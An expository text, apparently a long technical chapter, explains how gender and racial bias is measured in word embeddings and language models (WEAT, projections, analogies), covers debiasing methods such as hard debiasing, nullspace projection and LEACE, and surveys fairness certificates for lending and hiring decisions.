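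Bolukbasi and colleagues computed an overall score by averaging the absolute value of the projection onto $g$ across 327 occupations. They got 0.08 and took this as confirmation that many occupations have a substantial gender component. But two random directions in a 300-dimensional space would score about 0.05 on average, so the typical occupation may have only a slight gender component, and the extreme cases are better evidence than the average.

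Gender can also affect the similarity between two words that are unrelated to gender. For example, "receptionist" is closer to "softball" than to "football". When Bolukbasi and colleagues removed the gender component from the vectors for "receptionist" and "softball", the similarity fell by 67%.

Researchers have since applied the idea to language models such as BERT, which give a word a different vector in each sentence. Klein, Manna and Vanmassenhove (2026), in *Is She Even Relevant?*, trained a Dutch BERT model from scratch and located a gender direction in it. They gave it short sentences such as "Zij is een loodgieter" ("She is a plumber"). The model's vectors for professions often stayed on the male side even when the sentence made clear that the person was a woman. This result comes from one model, and current chatbots, which are much larger, may make better use of context.

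### The Word Embedding Association Test

*Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases* (Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan, 2017) adapts the Implicit Association Test from psychology, in which people sort words into paired categories and respond faster when the paired concepts seem similar to them. The Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT) replaces response time with the cosine of the angle between two word vectors, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles.

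The test uses two equally large sets of target words, $X$ and $Y$, such as technical and caring jobs, and two sets of attribute words, $A$ and $B$, such as male and female terms. The association of one target word $w$ is

$$s(w,A,B) = \underset{a\in A}{\text{mean}}\,\cos(\vec{w},\vec{a}) - \underset{b\in B}{\text{mean}}\,\cos(\vec{w},\vec{b})$$

and the effect size is

$$d = \frac{\text{mean}_{x\in X}\, s(x,A,B) - \text{mean}_{y\in Y}\, s(y,A,B)}{\text{std-dev}_{w\in X\cup Y}\, s(w,A,B)}$$

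Suppose an embedding has only two dimensions, with "he" at (1, 0) and "she" at (0, 1). Each is the only word in its attribute set. The first two words in the table form the set $X$, and the last two form $Y$.

| Target word | Vector | Cosine with "he" | Cosine with "she" | Association |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| engineer | (0.96, 0.28) | 0.96 | 0.28 | 0.68 |
| programmer | (0.80, 0.60) | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.20 |
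| librarian | (0.60, 0.80) | 0.60 | 0.80 | −0.20 |
| nurse | (0.28, 0.96) | 0.28 | 0.96 | −0.68 |

The average association is 0.44 for the first pair and −0.44 for the second, a difference of 0.88. The standard deviation of all four associations is 0.50, so the effect size is 0.88/0.50, or about 1.76. The largest possible value is 2.

A permutation test then checks whether chance could explain the difference. It divides the target words into two equal sets in every possible way and adds up the associations in each set. The *p*-value is the share of these divisions in which the first total exceeds the second by more than it does in the real sets. Here the real difference is 0.88 − (−0.88) = 1.76, and none of the six possible divisions exceeds it, so the *p*-value is 0. But a random division would produce the real sets one time in six, so four words are weak evidence. With eight words in each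 set, it would do so one time in 12,870.

Caliskan and colleagues ran the test on a GloVe embedding trained on 840 billion words from the web, using word lists from earlier psychological studies. The embedding reproduced every human bias they tested. The table gives some of the effect sizes.

| Targets | Attributes | People | Embedding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowers or insects | Pleasant or unpleasant | 1.35 | 1.50 |
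| European American or African American names | Pleasant or unpleasant | 1.17 | 1.41 |
| Male or female names | Career or family | 0.72 | 1.81 |
| Maths or arts | Male or female terms | 0.82 | 1.06 |
| Young or old people's names | Pleasant or unpleasant | 1.42 | 1.21 |

The two columns are not directly comparable, because one describes variation between people and the other variation between words. So the 1.81 for careers doesn't mean the embedding is more sexist than the people who took the psychological test.

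Caliskan and colleagues also tested names from a well-known hiring experiment, in which identical résumés were 50% more likely to get an interview offer with European American names than with African American names. The European American names were again closer to pleasant words, with effect sizes of 1.50 and 1.28 on two different lists of pleasant and unpleasant words. This is consistent with employers holding the same associations, but it can't show that the associations caused their decisions.

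### What embeddings show about society

Some of these associations are accurate. Across 50 US occupations, Caliskan and colleagues found a correlation of 0.90 between how strongly an occupation's vector was associated with women and the share of its workers who were women in 2015. Accurate associations can still cause harm when software applies them to individuals. Bolukbasi and colleagues imagine a search for computer science students that ranks John's page above Mary's, although the pages are identical except for the names.

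If embeddings reflect the society that produced the text, researchers can use old text to study the past. Garg and colleagues (2018) measured bias in embeddings for each decade of a century of US text and compared it with statistics on actual disparities to identify periods of social change, according to Friedman, Schmer-Galunder and colleagues (2019) in *Relating Word Embedding Gender Biases to Gender Gaps*. Jones, Amin and colleagues, in *Stereotypical Gender Associations in Language Have Decreased Over Time*, studied millions of English-language books from 1800 to 2000 and found that associations between gender and areas such as career, family and science had weakened.

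The gender associations in embeddings also differ between languages. Lewis and Lupyan (2020) compared these associations in 25 languages with psychological test results from 656,636 people, and found that a language's gender associations strongly predicted its speakers' implicit associations.

Friedman and colleagues used English-language tweets from 2018 to train a separate word2vec embedding for each of 99 countries and 51 US regions (the states and Washington, D.C.). They measured how far groups of words on topics such as government or crime leaned towards female terms, and compared the results with statistics on gender gaps.

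In states where words about threats, such as "dangerous" and "toxic", leaned more towards women, women earned less relative to men. The word scores accounted for about half the variation between states in the pay gap ($R^2$ = 0.51). Where words about crime leaned towards women, fewer state legislators were women ($R^2$ = 0.42). Across countries, women had more political power where words about government leaned towards women ($R^2$ = 0.28). Four random groups of words were much more weakly related to the gaps ($R^2$ of at most 0.09).

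The strongest of these results probably overstate the relationship. Friedman and colleagues compared many groups of words with many statistics, so some strong correlations could have arisen by chance. They also used a fifth of the places to choose the words in each group and included those places in the final calculation. English-language tweets may represent few people in countries where most people speak another language.

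Regional comparisons can also reflect something other than attitudes. *Regional Negative Bias in Word Embeddings Predicts Racial Animus* (2022) found that embedding bias predicted racial hostility only because of how often names appeared in the text. Friedman and colleagues' study is a reason to investigate a link between language and gender gaps, but it can't show that one causes the other.

### The dispute over analogies

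The most famous evidence of bias in embeddings comes from analogies. Software completes "man is to king as woman is to…" by taking the vector for "king", subtracting "man", adding "woman" and finding the nearest word, usually "queen". The same method completed "man is to computer programmer as woman is to…" with "homemaker".

In *Fair is Better than Sensational*, Nissim, van Noord and van der Goot (2019) point out that the standard code excludes the three input words from the possible answers, so it can't return "man is to doctor as woman is to doctor". They removed the restriction and ran the searches again.

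| Search | Answer with input words excluded | Answer with input words allowed |
|---|---|---|
| man : doctor, woman : ? | gynecologist | doctor |
| he : doctor, she : ? | nurse | doctor |
| man : computer programmer, woman : ? | homemaker | computer programmer |

Barring the method from repeating an input word clearly exaggerates the bias, but the answers it gives without this restriction don't show that the embedding is fair. On a standard set of analogies, accuracy fell from 74% to 21% without the restriction, mostly because the method gave answers such as "man is to king as woman is to king". A method that often repeats its input would complete "man is to doctor as woman is to" with "doctor" whether or not the embedding was biased.

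Bolukbasi and colleagues mostly used a different method, which finds pairs of words that differ in a similar way to "she" and "he". It produced 150 pairs. At least five of the ten crowdworkers rated 72 of these as gender-appropriate, such as "queen" and "king", and 29 as stereotyped, such as "nurse" and "surgeon". The method's results also depend on the vocabulary size. For "man is to doctor as woman is to…", it produced "nurse" with a vocabulary of 10,000 words, "midwife" with 50,000 and "gynecologist" with 100,000.

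People can also find a stereotype because they are looking for one. Nissim and colleagues describe a paper that reported the analogy "black is to criminal as caucasian is to police". The researchers had accidentally entered the search the wrong way round, so their actual result was "caucasian is to criminal as black is to police".

Nissim and colleagues agree that embeddings contain human biases, and object only to using analogies as evidence of them. Their criticism doesn't apply to the association test or the projections of occupations, because neither involves searching for a missing word.

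### Word lists and word frequency

The association test can give opposite results depending on the attribute words chosen. Ethayarajh and colleagues showed that, in the test, "door" is more male than "curtain" if the attribute words are "masculine" and "feminine", but more female if they are "man" and "woman". Both results have the maximum effect size of 2 and a *p*-value of 0.

These figures are less damaging than they look. With one target word on each side, the effect size is always 2 or −2, however small the difference. Two words can be divided in only two ways, so the *p*-value can only be 0 or 0.5. Caliskan and colleagues used at least six words in each target set and took their lists from earlier studies, which left them less room to pick words that would produce a particular result. They also got similar results with a word2vec embedding. Still, the example is a good reason to distrust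 a score based on a few hand-picked words.

The effect of word frequency is harder to avoid. A vector's length depends on how often the word appears, and the cosine divides the dot product by the lengths of both vectors. Suppose a word's vector has length 1 and a dot product of 2 with the vectors for both "pleasant" and "awful", which have lengths 4 and 5. The cosines are 0.5 and 0.4, so the test measures a bias towards "pleasant" even though the dot products are equal. Ethayarajh and colleagues conclude that the test systematically overestimates bias. That is true for words with no bias, but for other words the error could hide a real association.

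Differences in word frequency are a smaller problem for gender than for lists of pleasant and unpleasant words, because pairs such as "man" and "woman" appear about equally often. Ethayarajh and colleagues propose using the dot product of a word's vector with a direction such as "man" minus "woman", without dividing by the length of the word's vector. This measure should change little if "king" and "queen" replace "man" and "woman".

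Software can also choose the words to test. *What are the biases in my word embedding?* (2018) describes a method that generates association tests automatically. Crowdworkers confirmed that the biases it found largely matched human stereotypes. The method could find biases that a researcher wouldn't think to test for. For example, a US expert might overlook the link between Indian surnames and caste.

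### Whether a high score predicts harm

WEAT is still "arguably the most popular benchmark" for bias in word embeddings, according to *Revisiting Noise in Natural Language Processing for Computational Social Science* (2025). Developers who use it to check their software assume that a lower score for the embedding means less bias in the software.

Goldfarb-Tarrant, Marchant and colleagues (2020) tested this assumption in *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias*. They trained embeddings, altered them to be more or less biased, and used each version in two kinds of software. The first identified which person a pronoun refers to, and they checked whether it made more mistakes when a sentence went against a stereotype, such as one about a female farmer. The second detected hate speech, and they compared its performance on abuse aimed at men and at women.

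In the tests, no relationship between WEAT scores and bias in the software held across tasks, languages and training methods. On the pronoun task, the correlation was moderate and positive for one training method, but there was none for the other. In some hate-speech tests, the correlation was negative. Even before any alterations, the two training methods produced opposite gaps. The share of flagged posts that were really hateful was 10 points higher for abuse aimed at men with one method and 4 points lower with the other.

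*Analyzing Correlations Between Intrinsic and Extrinsic Bias Metrics of Static Word Embeddings* (Katô and Miyao, 2024) replied that the earlier study often compared different biases. An association between men and maths, for example, needn't affect whether software links the pronoun "he" to a secretary. Katô and Miyao repeated the experiment on 45 embeddings, taking the words for the association test from the data used to test the software. With these words, the correlations for the pronoun task were between 0.83 and 0.91, compared with −0.22 to 0.11 with the standard word lists.

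This is close to a best case for the association test, because Katô and Miyao also used those words to decide how to alter the embeddings. For hate speech, matching the words made little difference, and correlations ranged from −0.23 to 0.33. They suggest this is because a hateful word doesn't necessarily make a post hateful, whereas the pronoun task depends directly on the link between a job and a gender.

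*Choose Your Lenses* (2022) found a similar pattern in language models. A measure of bias that had correlated strongly with bias in applications no longer did so when calculated on a different dataset.

Even if the correlation is strong, the association test can't replace testing the software. When the WEAT score was zero, Katô and Miyao still found an accuracy gap of about 0.1, on a scale from 0 to 1, between stereotypical and anti-stereotypical sentences in the pronoun task.

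## Removing stereotypes from word embeddings

The simplest way to remove a gender stereotype from an embedding is to subtract the gender direction from every word that shouldn't have a gender. This eliminates the bias measured along that direction, but other directions can carry the same stereotype, which is harder to fix.

### Hard debiasing

Bolukbasi and colleagues call their version of this method hard debiasing. It changes the vectors after training, so a developer doesn't need the original text. The developer first has to list the words that are gendered by definition, such as "queen" and "brother". Bolukbasi and colleagues picked 218 of these with the help of a dictionary, then trained a classifier that extended the list to 6,449 of the 3 million terms in their embedding. The list is partly a matter of judgement, because a word like "nursing" is neutral when it means the profession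 but gendered when it means nursing a baby.

The method treats all other words as neutral. Its first step, neutralizing, removes the gender direction $g$ from each neutral word $\vec{w}$ and rescales the result to length 1:

$$\vec{w}' = \frac{\vec{w} - (\vec{w}\cdot g)\,g}{\lVert \vec{w} - (\vec{w}\cdot g)\,g \rVert}$$

Suppose an embedding has only two dimensions, the gender direction is (1, 0), and the vector for "babysit" is (0.6, 0.8). The projection onto the gender direction is 0.6. Subtracting 0.6 × (1, 0) leaves (0, 0.8), and dividing that vector by its length, 0.8, gives (0, 1). Every neutral word in this embedding would end up at (0, 1) or (0, −1), but an embedding with 300 dimensions has 299 other dimensions in which neutral words can differ.

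Neutralizing is not enough to put "babysit" at the same distance from "grandmother" and "grandfather", because those two words may also differ in ways unrelated to the gender direction. If "grandmother" is (0.8, 0.6) and "grandfather" is (0, 1), their dot products with the neutralized "babysit" are 0.6 and 1. The second step, equalizing, averages the parts of the two vectors that lie outside the gender direction. It then gives the words equal and opposite gender components, just large enough to make each vector's length 1:

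$$\nu \pm \sqrt{1-\lVert\nu\rVert^2}\;g$$

where $\nu$ is the average of the pair with the gender direction removed. Here $\nu$ is (0, 0.8), so "grandmother" becomes (0.6, 0.8) and "grandfather" becomes (−0.6, 0.8). Both now have a dot product of 0.8 with "babysit".

Equalizing can also erase useful differences. People "grandfather" a regulation but don't "grandmother" one, and software that predicts the next word should reflect that difference. Bolukbasi and colleagues offer a softer version that balances removing bias against preserving the original similarities, but it removed fewer stereotypes.

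To test hard debiasing, they generated a new set of 150 analogies for "she" and "he" from the debiased embedding and had crowdworkers rate them as before. The share rated as stereotyped fell from 19% to 6%. The number of gender-appropriate analogies hardly changed, and scores on three standard tests of embedding quality moved by at most 0.4 points.

The fall from 19% to 6% is limited evidence that hard debiasing removes stereotypes. Hard debiasing puts the difference between any two neutral words at right angles to the difference between "she" and "he". A pair such as "nurse" and "surgeon" therefore can't score above zero in the search for analogies, even if "nurse" is still surrounded by other jobs that people associate with women.

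### The associations that remain

Gonen and Goldberg (2019), in *Lipstick on a Pig*, tested whether they could recover the original stereotypes from debiased vectors. They took the 500 words that had leaned most male before debiasing and the 500 that had leaned most female, excluding words on the list of gendered terms. They then used k-means, an algorithm that groups nearby vectors, to sort the 1,000 debiased vectors into two clusters without gender labels. If debiasing had removed the stereotypes, the clusters should have matched the original leanings for about half the words.

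In a second test, they trained a classifier on 1,000 strongly biased words and had it predict the original gender leanings of 4,000 others. They ran both tests on hard debiasing and on gender-neutral GloVe, which trains a new embedding with gender concentrated in one coordinate that users can drop.

| Method | Test | Accuracy without debiasing | Accuracy with debiasing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard debiasing | Clustering | 99.9% | 92.5% |
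| Hard debiasing | Classifier | 98.25% | 88.88% |
| Gender-neutral GloVe | Clustering | 100% | 85.6% |
| Gender-neutral GloVe | Classifier | 98.65% | 96.53% |

Most of the information was still there because a single direction contributes little to the similarity between two words. Write each vector as a gender component plus everything else, $\vec{w} = \vec{w}_g + \vec{w}_\perp$. The dot product of two words is then

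$$\vec{w}\cdot\vec{v} = \vec{w}_g\cdot\vec{v}_g + \vec{w}_\perp\cdot\vec{v}_\perp$$

Suppose "nurse" and "receptionist" have a similarity of 0.60, and each has a projection of 0.3 onto the gender direction. The gender direction contributes 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09 to the similarity. Removing it leaves 0.51, and rescaling the vectors raises that to 0.51/0.91, or 0.56, so the two words are still neighbours. For two occupations with a projection of 0.08, the average in the Google News embedding, the gender direction contributes less than 0.01.

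"Nurse" is therefore no closer to "she" than to "he" after hard debiasing, but still close to "receptionist" and "caregiver". Gonen and Goldberg measured this by counting how many of each profession's nearest neighbours had originally leaned male. The correlation between this count and the profession's original bias fell from 0.747 to 0.606 after hard debiasing.

Gonen and Goldberg argue that a word's neighbours matter more than its distance to "he" and "she". The résumés given to a hiring filter might contain no pronouns, but the filter could learn from past hiring to favour words that men tend to use, and then favour similar words too. Bolukbasi and colleagues had also noticed such indirect bias. After hard debiasing, "receptionist" was no longer among the five occupations that leaned most towards "softball" rather than "football". But they had no overall measure of indirect bias, and one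 improved example doesn't contradict Gonen and Goldberg's results.

The results probably overstate how much stereotyping remains. The most biased words included "breastfeeding" and "bra" on one side and "teammates" and "training camp" on the other, so an algorithm could separate many of them by topic. "Mathematician" should stay close to "geometry" even in an embedding with no gender bias. A method that scored 50% on the clustering test might have destroyed much legitimate meaning.

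### Removing more directions

One response is to remove several gender directions. In *What Does Debiasing Really Remove?*, Kresin, Dieffi and Caspi (2026) tried this on GloVe, word2vec and fastText embeddings. They found the principal components of the differences between pairs such as "he" and "she", then removed increasing numbers of them. The first component accounted for about 48% of the variation in these differences, and the first five for nearly 80%.

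Removing the first component brought the average projection of neutral words onto the gender direction almost to zero in all three embeddings. This is nearly true by definition, since the method removes the direction that the measure uses. As Kresin and colleagues removed more components, scores on the association test (WEAT) rose and fell in a different pattern for each embedding, and no single component changed them much. The vectors also moved further from their original positions, and more words changed neighbours. Removing extra directions of this kind therefore distorts the embeddings further without reliably improving WEAT scores.

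The problem may be the choice of directions. Pairs such as "he" and "she" show how explicitly gendered words differ, but a stereotype may follow a different pattern. Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, let a classifier find the directions instead. Their method, iterative nullspace projection, works as follows:

1. Label the words by their original gender leaning and train a linear classifier to predict the labels. With two groups, the classifier relies on a single direction $u$, scaled to length 1.
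2. Remove that direction from every vector by replacing $\vec{x}$ with $\vec{x} - (\vec{x}\cdot u)\,u$. The classifier is now useless, because every word has the same score.
3. Train a new classifier on the changed vectors. It has to find another direction that predicts gender.
4. Repeat until no linear classifier does better than guessing the most common label.

Removing ten learned directions reduced a linear classifier's accuracy at predicting gender to 54.4%, while removing ten directions derived from hand-picked word pairs reduced it only to 80.7%. After 35 rounds, accuracy had fallen from 100% to 49.3%, and k-means clusters no longer matched gender. Three association tests with male and female names, which had all shown significant bias after hard debiasing, no longer did.

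The new vectors also agreed better with people's judgements of how similar words are. On one standard test, the correlation rose from 0.373 to 0.489. This may not contradict the damage that Kresin and colleagues found, because they counted any change in a word's neighbours as damage, and some changes may be improvements.

Less encouragingly, the correlation between a profession's original bias and that of its neighbours fell only from 0.852 to 0.734, and a small neural network, which can combine inputs in nonlinear ways, still recovered gender with 85.0% accuracy. The type of nonlinear classifier that Gonen and Goldberg had used did no better than chance on the same vectors, so a developer who tested only with that type would have concluded that the gender information was gone.

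Thirty-five rounds may also be more than necessary. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) removed only the difference between the two groups' average vectors. This single projection hid gender from linear classifiers about as well as the repeated version did and changed fewer neighbours, although the repeated version had better WEAT scores.

### LEACE and its guarantee

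The difference between the groups' averages turns out to be exactly what a linear classifier needs. *LEACE* (2023) proves that two conditions are equivalent:

- No linear predictor of the group does better than one that ignores the vectors and always gives the same answer.
- The average vector is the same in every group.

"Better" here means a lower average loss, for any convex loss function. This includes the usual loss for training a logistic regression.

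If all the groups have the same average, a predictor can do no better than a constant answer. Because the loss is convex, a predictor's average loss within a group is at least its loss at the group's average, and when the groups share an average, this is the loss from giving the same answer for every word. If the averages differ, a predictor can reduce its logistic loss by giving a small weight to the direction in which they differ.

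LEACE (least-squares concept erasure) makes the averages equal while moving the vectors as little as possible. It first rescales the data so that they vary equally in all directions and are uncorrelated, which is known as whitening. It then finds the part of each vector that correlates with the group, reverses the whitening on that part and subtracts it. With two groups, the formula reduces to

$$r(\vec{x}) = \vec{x} - \frac{\delta^\top \Sigma^{-1}(\vec{x}-\mu)}{\delta^\top \Sigma^{-1}\delta}\;\delta$$

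where $\delta$ is the difference between the two groups' averages, $\mu$ is the overall average and $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix, which records how the dimensions vary together. The method removes only one dimension. To erase 18 parts of speech from a language model's vectors, LEACE removed 17 dimensions, while 20 rounds of nullspace projection removed 360 and still left some linear information.

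#### How nonlinear classifiers escape

Two groups can have the same average but different distributions. Suppose that after erasure, half the words in one group have the value 1 on some dimension and half have −1, while every word in the other group has 0. Both groups average 0, so a logistic regression trained on this dimension gives every word the same prediction. But a classifier that squares the value gets 1 for the first group and 0 for the second, so it separates them perfectly.

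LEACE guarantees that any linear score has the same average in both groups, but the groups' approval rates at a cutoff can still differ, as they can with credit scores.

*LEACE* conjectures that no practical method can prevent every nonlinear classifier from detecting the attribute without destroying useful information, unless the developer knows in detail how the data arose. In the worst case, the vectors could hold the attribute in encrypted form. *Shielded Representations* (2023) attempts nonlinear removal by training neural networks to detect the attribute and using their gradients to choose a separate direction to remove from each vector. But earlier nonlinear methods that worked against one type of classifier often failed against others.

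#### Gaps within a profession

A different weakness appears even with linear classifiers. *LEACE* tested the method on short biographies that the language model BERT had turned into vectors. A classifier predicted each person's profession from the vectors, and the test compared how often it was right about women and about men in the same profession, which is the comparison used in equal opportunity.

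| | Accuracy | Typical gap between women and men |
|---|---|---|
| Original vectors | 79.3% | 0.198 |
| After LEACE | 77.3% | 0.084 |
| After LEACE, with the classifier retrained | 78.1% | 0.158 |

Erasing gender more than halved the gap at first, but retraining the classifier brought most of it back, even though the retrained classifier used only vectors from which LEACE had removed all linear information about gender.

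He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, prove a result that helps to explain this. Suppose a set of biographies covers only nurses and surgeons, and 80% of the women and 30% of the men are nurses. A good linear score might average 1 for nurses and 0 for surgeons, whatever their sex. It would then average 0.8 for women and 0.3 for men, and LEACE rules out any such gap. One way to equalise the averages is to lower every woman's score by 0.5. Female nurses then average 0.5 and male nurses 1, so the score now differs by sex within the same profession.

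If the attribute and the task are associated, erasing the attribute across the whole population generally leaves linear scores that either can't do the task or reveal the attribute among people with the same task label. This is a version of the conflict between demographic parity and equalized odds.

He and colleagues tested this on images. In one hospital's chest X-rays, 88% of the images with a chest tube showed a collapsed lung, compared with 11% of the others. After LEACE had erased information about the tube, a classifier could still tell which images with the same diagnosis had one. They proposed a variant that equalises the averages within each diagnosis. It recovered most of the diagnostic accuracy lost with LEACE, but by design it leaves an overall difference between images with and without a tube. Ravfogel and colleagues had used a similar idea for biographies, training each round's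 classifier on people from a single profession.

He and colleagues also point out that the method guarantees equal averages only on the data used to fit it. The averages will differ slightly for new words or people, so a linear classifier may do a little better than chance on them.

### Language models that decide fairly

Language models such as BERT don't have one fixed vector per word, so a developer can't simply correct a list of vectors. Klein and colleagues found that gender in their Dutch model was spread over many dimensions, as it is in ordinary embeddings.

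Developers can instead train the model further on text with the genders swapped. Hossain, Haque and colleagues did this with BERT and several related models in *Exploring and Mitigating Gender Bias in Encoder-Based Transformer Models* (2025). They scored bias from the probabilities that a model gives to words such as "he" and "she" in sentences about professions. For the smaller version of BERT, the score fell from 1.27 to 0.08. This score measures the model's predictions, and Gonen and Goldberg's results suggest that the difference may remain in its vectors.

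In *Fair outputs, Biased Internals*, Tripathy and Buckmann (2026) tested Gemma-3-12B, a Google model with downloadable weights, on mortgage decisions. They wrote 1,500 pairs of applications. The two applications in each pair had the same credit score, income, loan amount, loan-to-value ratio and county, but one had a name associated with Black Americans and the other a name associated with white Americans. The model had to approve or refuse each application.

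The model approved 27.13% of the applications with Black-associated names and 27.27% of those with White-associated names. It treated the two versions differently in only 22 pairs, favouring the White-associated name in 12 and the Black-associated name in 10. An audit of its decisions would have found no bias. Passing this test doesn't guarantee equal treatment when the cue is something other than a name. Llama-3.1-8B also passed, but in an earlier experiment it had refused applications from minority neighbourhoods much more often.

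#### The difference inside the model

Gemma processes text through 48 layers, each of which updates the vector for every piece of text. Tripathy and Buckmann took the vector at the end of the application, where the model is about to decide, and calculated the average difference between the two versions at each layer $l$:

$$\mu^l = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i}\left(h^l_{i,B} - h^l_{i,W}\right)$$

Here $h^l_{i,B}$ and $h^l_{i,W}$ are the vectors for the two versions of pair $i$, and $N$ is the number of pairs. The length of this difference grew from almost zero in the first layer to about 1,200 in the second-to-last layer, then dropped to about 8 in the last.

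The difference began to grow noticeably at layer 24 and peaked at layer 46, but the vectors also got longer. Relative to their size, the difference was about 1% at both layers.

To find out whether the difference could affect decisions, Tripathy and Buckmann added multiples of it to the model's vectors while the model was processing an application:

$$\tilde{h}^l = h^l + \alpha\,\mu^l$$

A positive $\alpha$ moves an application towards the average for Black-associated names, and a negative one moves it the other way. In a sample of 100 pairs, the model had approved 32 applications with White-associated names and 31 with Black-associated names. With $\alpha = 40$ at layers 18 to 24, almost all the 32 approvals turned into refusals. Moving applications with Black-associated names towards the White average had much less effect and rarely turned refusals into approvals.

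Tripathy and Buckmann conclude that the model has learned to ignore racial information that could still influence it, and that this hidden bias works mainly in one direction. The later layers give some support to the first claim, because the difference was largest there but adding more of it changed few decisions. When they took the difference from layer 46 and added it at layer 24, $\alpha = 10$ was enough to reverse all 32 approvals, so the late difference isn't just noise. But it is also much longer than the difference from layer 24, which may be why a smaller multiple was enough.

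#### How much the reversals prove

The interventions were very large, adding 40 times the average difference that changing the name on an application makes to a vector. If that difference is about 1% of the vector's size, an intervention changes the vector by about 40% of its size. Changing the name alone left almost every decision unchanged.

Tripathy and Buckmann repeated the test with pairs of names from the same racial group to check whether any difference between names would have the same effect. These differences reversed far fewer approvals, but they were much shorter, so the same multiple produced a smaller change. Testing random directions of equal length would show more clearly whether race matters here or only the size of the change.

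The asymmetry is also hard to interpret. Turning a refusal into an approval may mean overriding a poor credit score, which could be difficult whatever the applicant's name. The direction of the asymmetry also depends on the model. Qwen2.5-14B also made equal decisions and had a growing internal difference, but its decisions were easier to reverse for applicants with Black-associated names. The internal difference grew in Llama-3.1-8B too, but strong interventions made the output incoherent. All three models are small by current standards, and training methods differ between developers.

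The experiment is good evidence that a model can make equal decisions while retaining racial information. It is weaker evidence that retaining this information puts applicants at risk in ordinary use. Tripathy and Buckmann recommend that auditors test a model's internal vectors as well as its decisions. They leave open whether developers should try to remove the racial information, since it may have legitimate uses.

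LEACE is one way to try to remove stereotypes, because it removes the average difference between two groups. Erasing this difference at one layer might not be enough, since later layers could reconstruct it from nonlinear traces. *LEACE* therefore proposes "concept scrubbing", which fits an eraser at the first layer, passes the changed vectors to the second layer, fits another eraser there, and continues to the end of the model.

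In a test on Llama models from 2023, scrubbing parts of speech raised the smallest model's prediction error from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte of text, while removing random directions had no measurable effect. Parts of speech matter for predicting almost every word, so scrubbing race would probably raise the error less, but the test didn't cover race or any lending decision.

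## Certificates of fairness between groups

A lender can certify its data instead of one particular model. If nobody can predict the protected attribute well from inputs such as income and debts, the gap in approval rates between groups is limited for every current or future model that uses only those inputs.

### Predicting the group from the inputs

In *Certifying and removing disparate impact*, Feldman, Friedler and colleagues (2014) derived a fairness certificate for the four-fifths rule. They score predictions of an applicant's group by balanced error, the average of the error rates in the two groups. Random guessing gives 0.5 and perfect prediction gives 0. Plain accuracy would be misleading because if 95% of applicants belong to group A, always guessing A is right 95% of the time without using any information from the applications.

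The proof uses the lending decision itself to guess the group: A for everyone the lender approves and B for everyone it refuses. If the lender approves a share $\alpha$ of group A and $\beta$ of group B, the guess is wrong for $1-\alpha$ of group A and $\beta$ of group B. Its balanced error is

$$\frac{1-\alpha+\beta}{2}$$

If group B is the disadvantaged group and the decision fails the four-fifths rule, $\beta$ is below $0.8\alpha$, so $\alpha$ is above $1.25\beta$. The balanced error is then below

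$$\frac{1-1.25\beta+\beta}{2} = \frac{1}{2}-\frac{\beta}{8}$$

The lender in the two-group example approves 80% of group A and 56% of group B. The guess has a balanced error of (0.20 + 0.56)/2 = 0.38, which is below the bound of 0.5 − 0.07 = 0.43, as it must be for a lender that fails the rule.

The inputs to a decision can be certified if even the best possible predictor of a person's group from those inputs has a balanced error above the bound, because then no decision based on them can fail the rule.

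The bound depends on $\beta$, the lender's approval rate for group B. If the best predictor has a balanced error of 0.47, the certificate covers only lenders that approve more than 24% of group B. A stricter lender could approve 2% of group B and 4% of the other group, a ratio of 0.5, and guessing an applicant's group from the decision would still have a balanced error of 0.49. Feldman and colleagues note that a company could exploit this by interviewing many people from the protected group without hiring them, which lowers $\beta$.

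A bigger difficulty is that nobody knows how good the best possible predictor is. Feldman and colleagues trained a support vector machine, a standard type of classifier, to minimise balanced error. If it predicts group membership badly, a better method might still predict it well, so in practice the test is closer to an audit than a proof. It worked fairly well on their three datasets, wrongly clearing only a few cases, all very close to the bound.

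Failing the test also proves little, because it shows only that someone could build a decision that breaks the four-fifths rule, for instance by approving everyone the predictor assigns to group A. The lender's own model may not break the rule.

### Repairing the inputs

When the inputs predict an applicant's group, Feldman and colleagues propose changing them. Their repair replaces each applicant's value with the value at the same rank in a distribution that the groups share. With two groups, the shared value at each rank is halfway between the groups' own values.

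In the paper's invented example, women's test scores average 550 with a standard deviation of 100, and men's average 400 with a standard deviation of 50. A woman with 750 and a man with 500 are both two standard deviations above their group's average, so both get a repaired score of 625. The repair keeps the order of scores within each group. A partial repair moves each score only part of the way to its repaired value, so a half repair would give the woman 687.5 and the man 562.5.

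Repair reduces accuracy much more on some datasets than on others. Feldman and colleagues measured how well a classifier predicted the real outcome, on a balanced scale where 50% is no better than chance. On the Adult income data, full repair lowered accuracy from about 74% to 72%. On German Credit, where the classifier predicted credit risk and the groups were people on either side of age 25, accuracy fell from about 72% to 50%.

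The method also repairs each input separately, so combinations of inputs can still reveal a person's group. Suppose people with high incomes tend to have large debts in one group and small debts in the other. After the repair, income and debt each have the same distribution in both groups, but a model can still use the two together to predict a person's group.

The repair may also legally count as disparate treatment because, like separate cutoffs, it uses each applicant's group in every decision. Feldman and colleagues point to *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), in which an employer discarded the results of a promotion test that had a disparate impact. The Supreme Court held that this was disparate treatment of the majority group.

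### Checking a program against a model of the population

If the lender already has a model, it can try to prove something about that model alone, but it needs some description of who will apply. *Quantifying Program Bias* (Albarghouthi, D'Antoni and colleagues, 2017) presents FairSquare, a tool that takes two programs, one that makes the decisions and another, called a population model, that generates random applicants.

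In the hiring example, the population model assigns each person an ethnicity, years of experience and a college ranking. The ranking is five places worse for members of the minority. The hiring program never reads ethnicity. It accepts anyone from a top-five college and anyone with enough experience relative to their college's ranking.

Each possible applicant is a point in a space with one dimension per random input, and the people the program hires fill some region of that space. FairSquare packs that region with boxes, because the probability of landing in a box is easy to calculate. Adding up the boxes' probabilities gives a lower bound on the probability of being hired, and doing the same for people the program rejects gives an upper bound. Using more boxes brings the two bounds closer together.

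The tool can stop well before it has exact answers. Suppose the boxes show that the program hires 40–42% of the minority and 50–52% of everyone else. The ratio of the two rates is then between 0.40/0.52 = 0.77 and 0.42/0.50 = 0.84, so the program could pass or fail the four-fifths rule. If more boxes narrow the rates to 40.5–41% and 51.5–52%, the ratio is at most 0.796 and the program fails.

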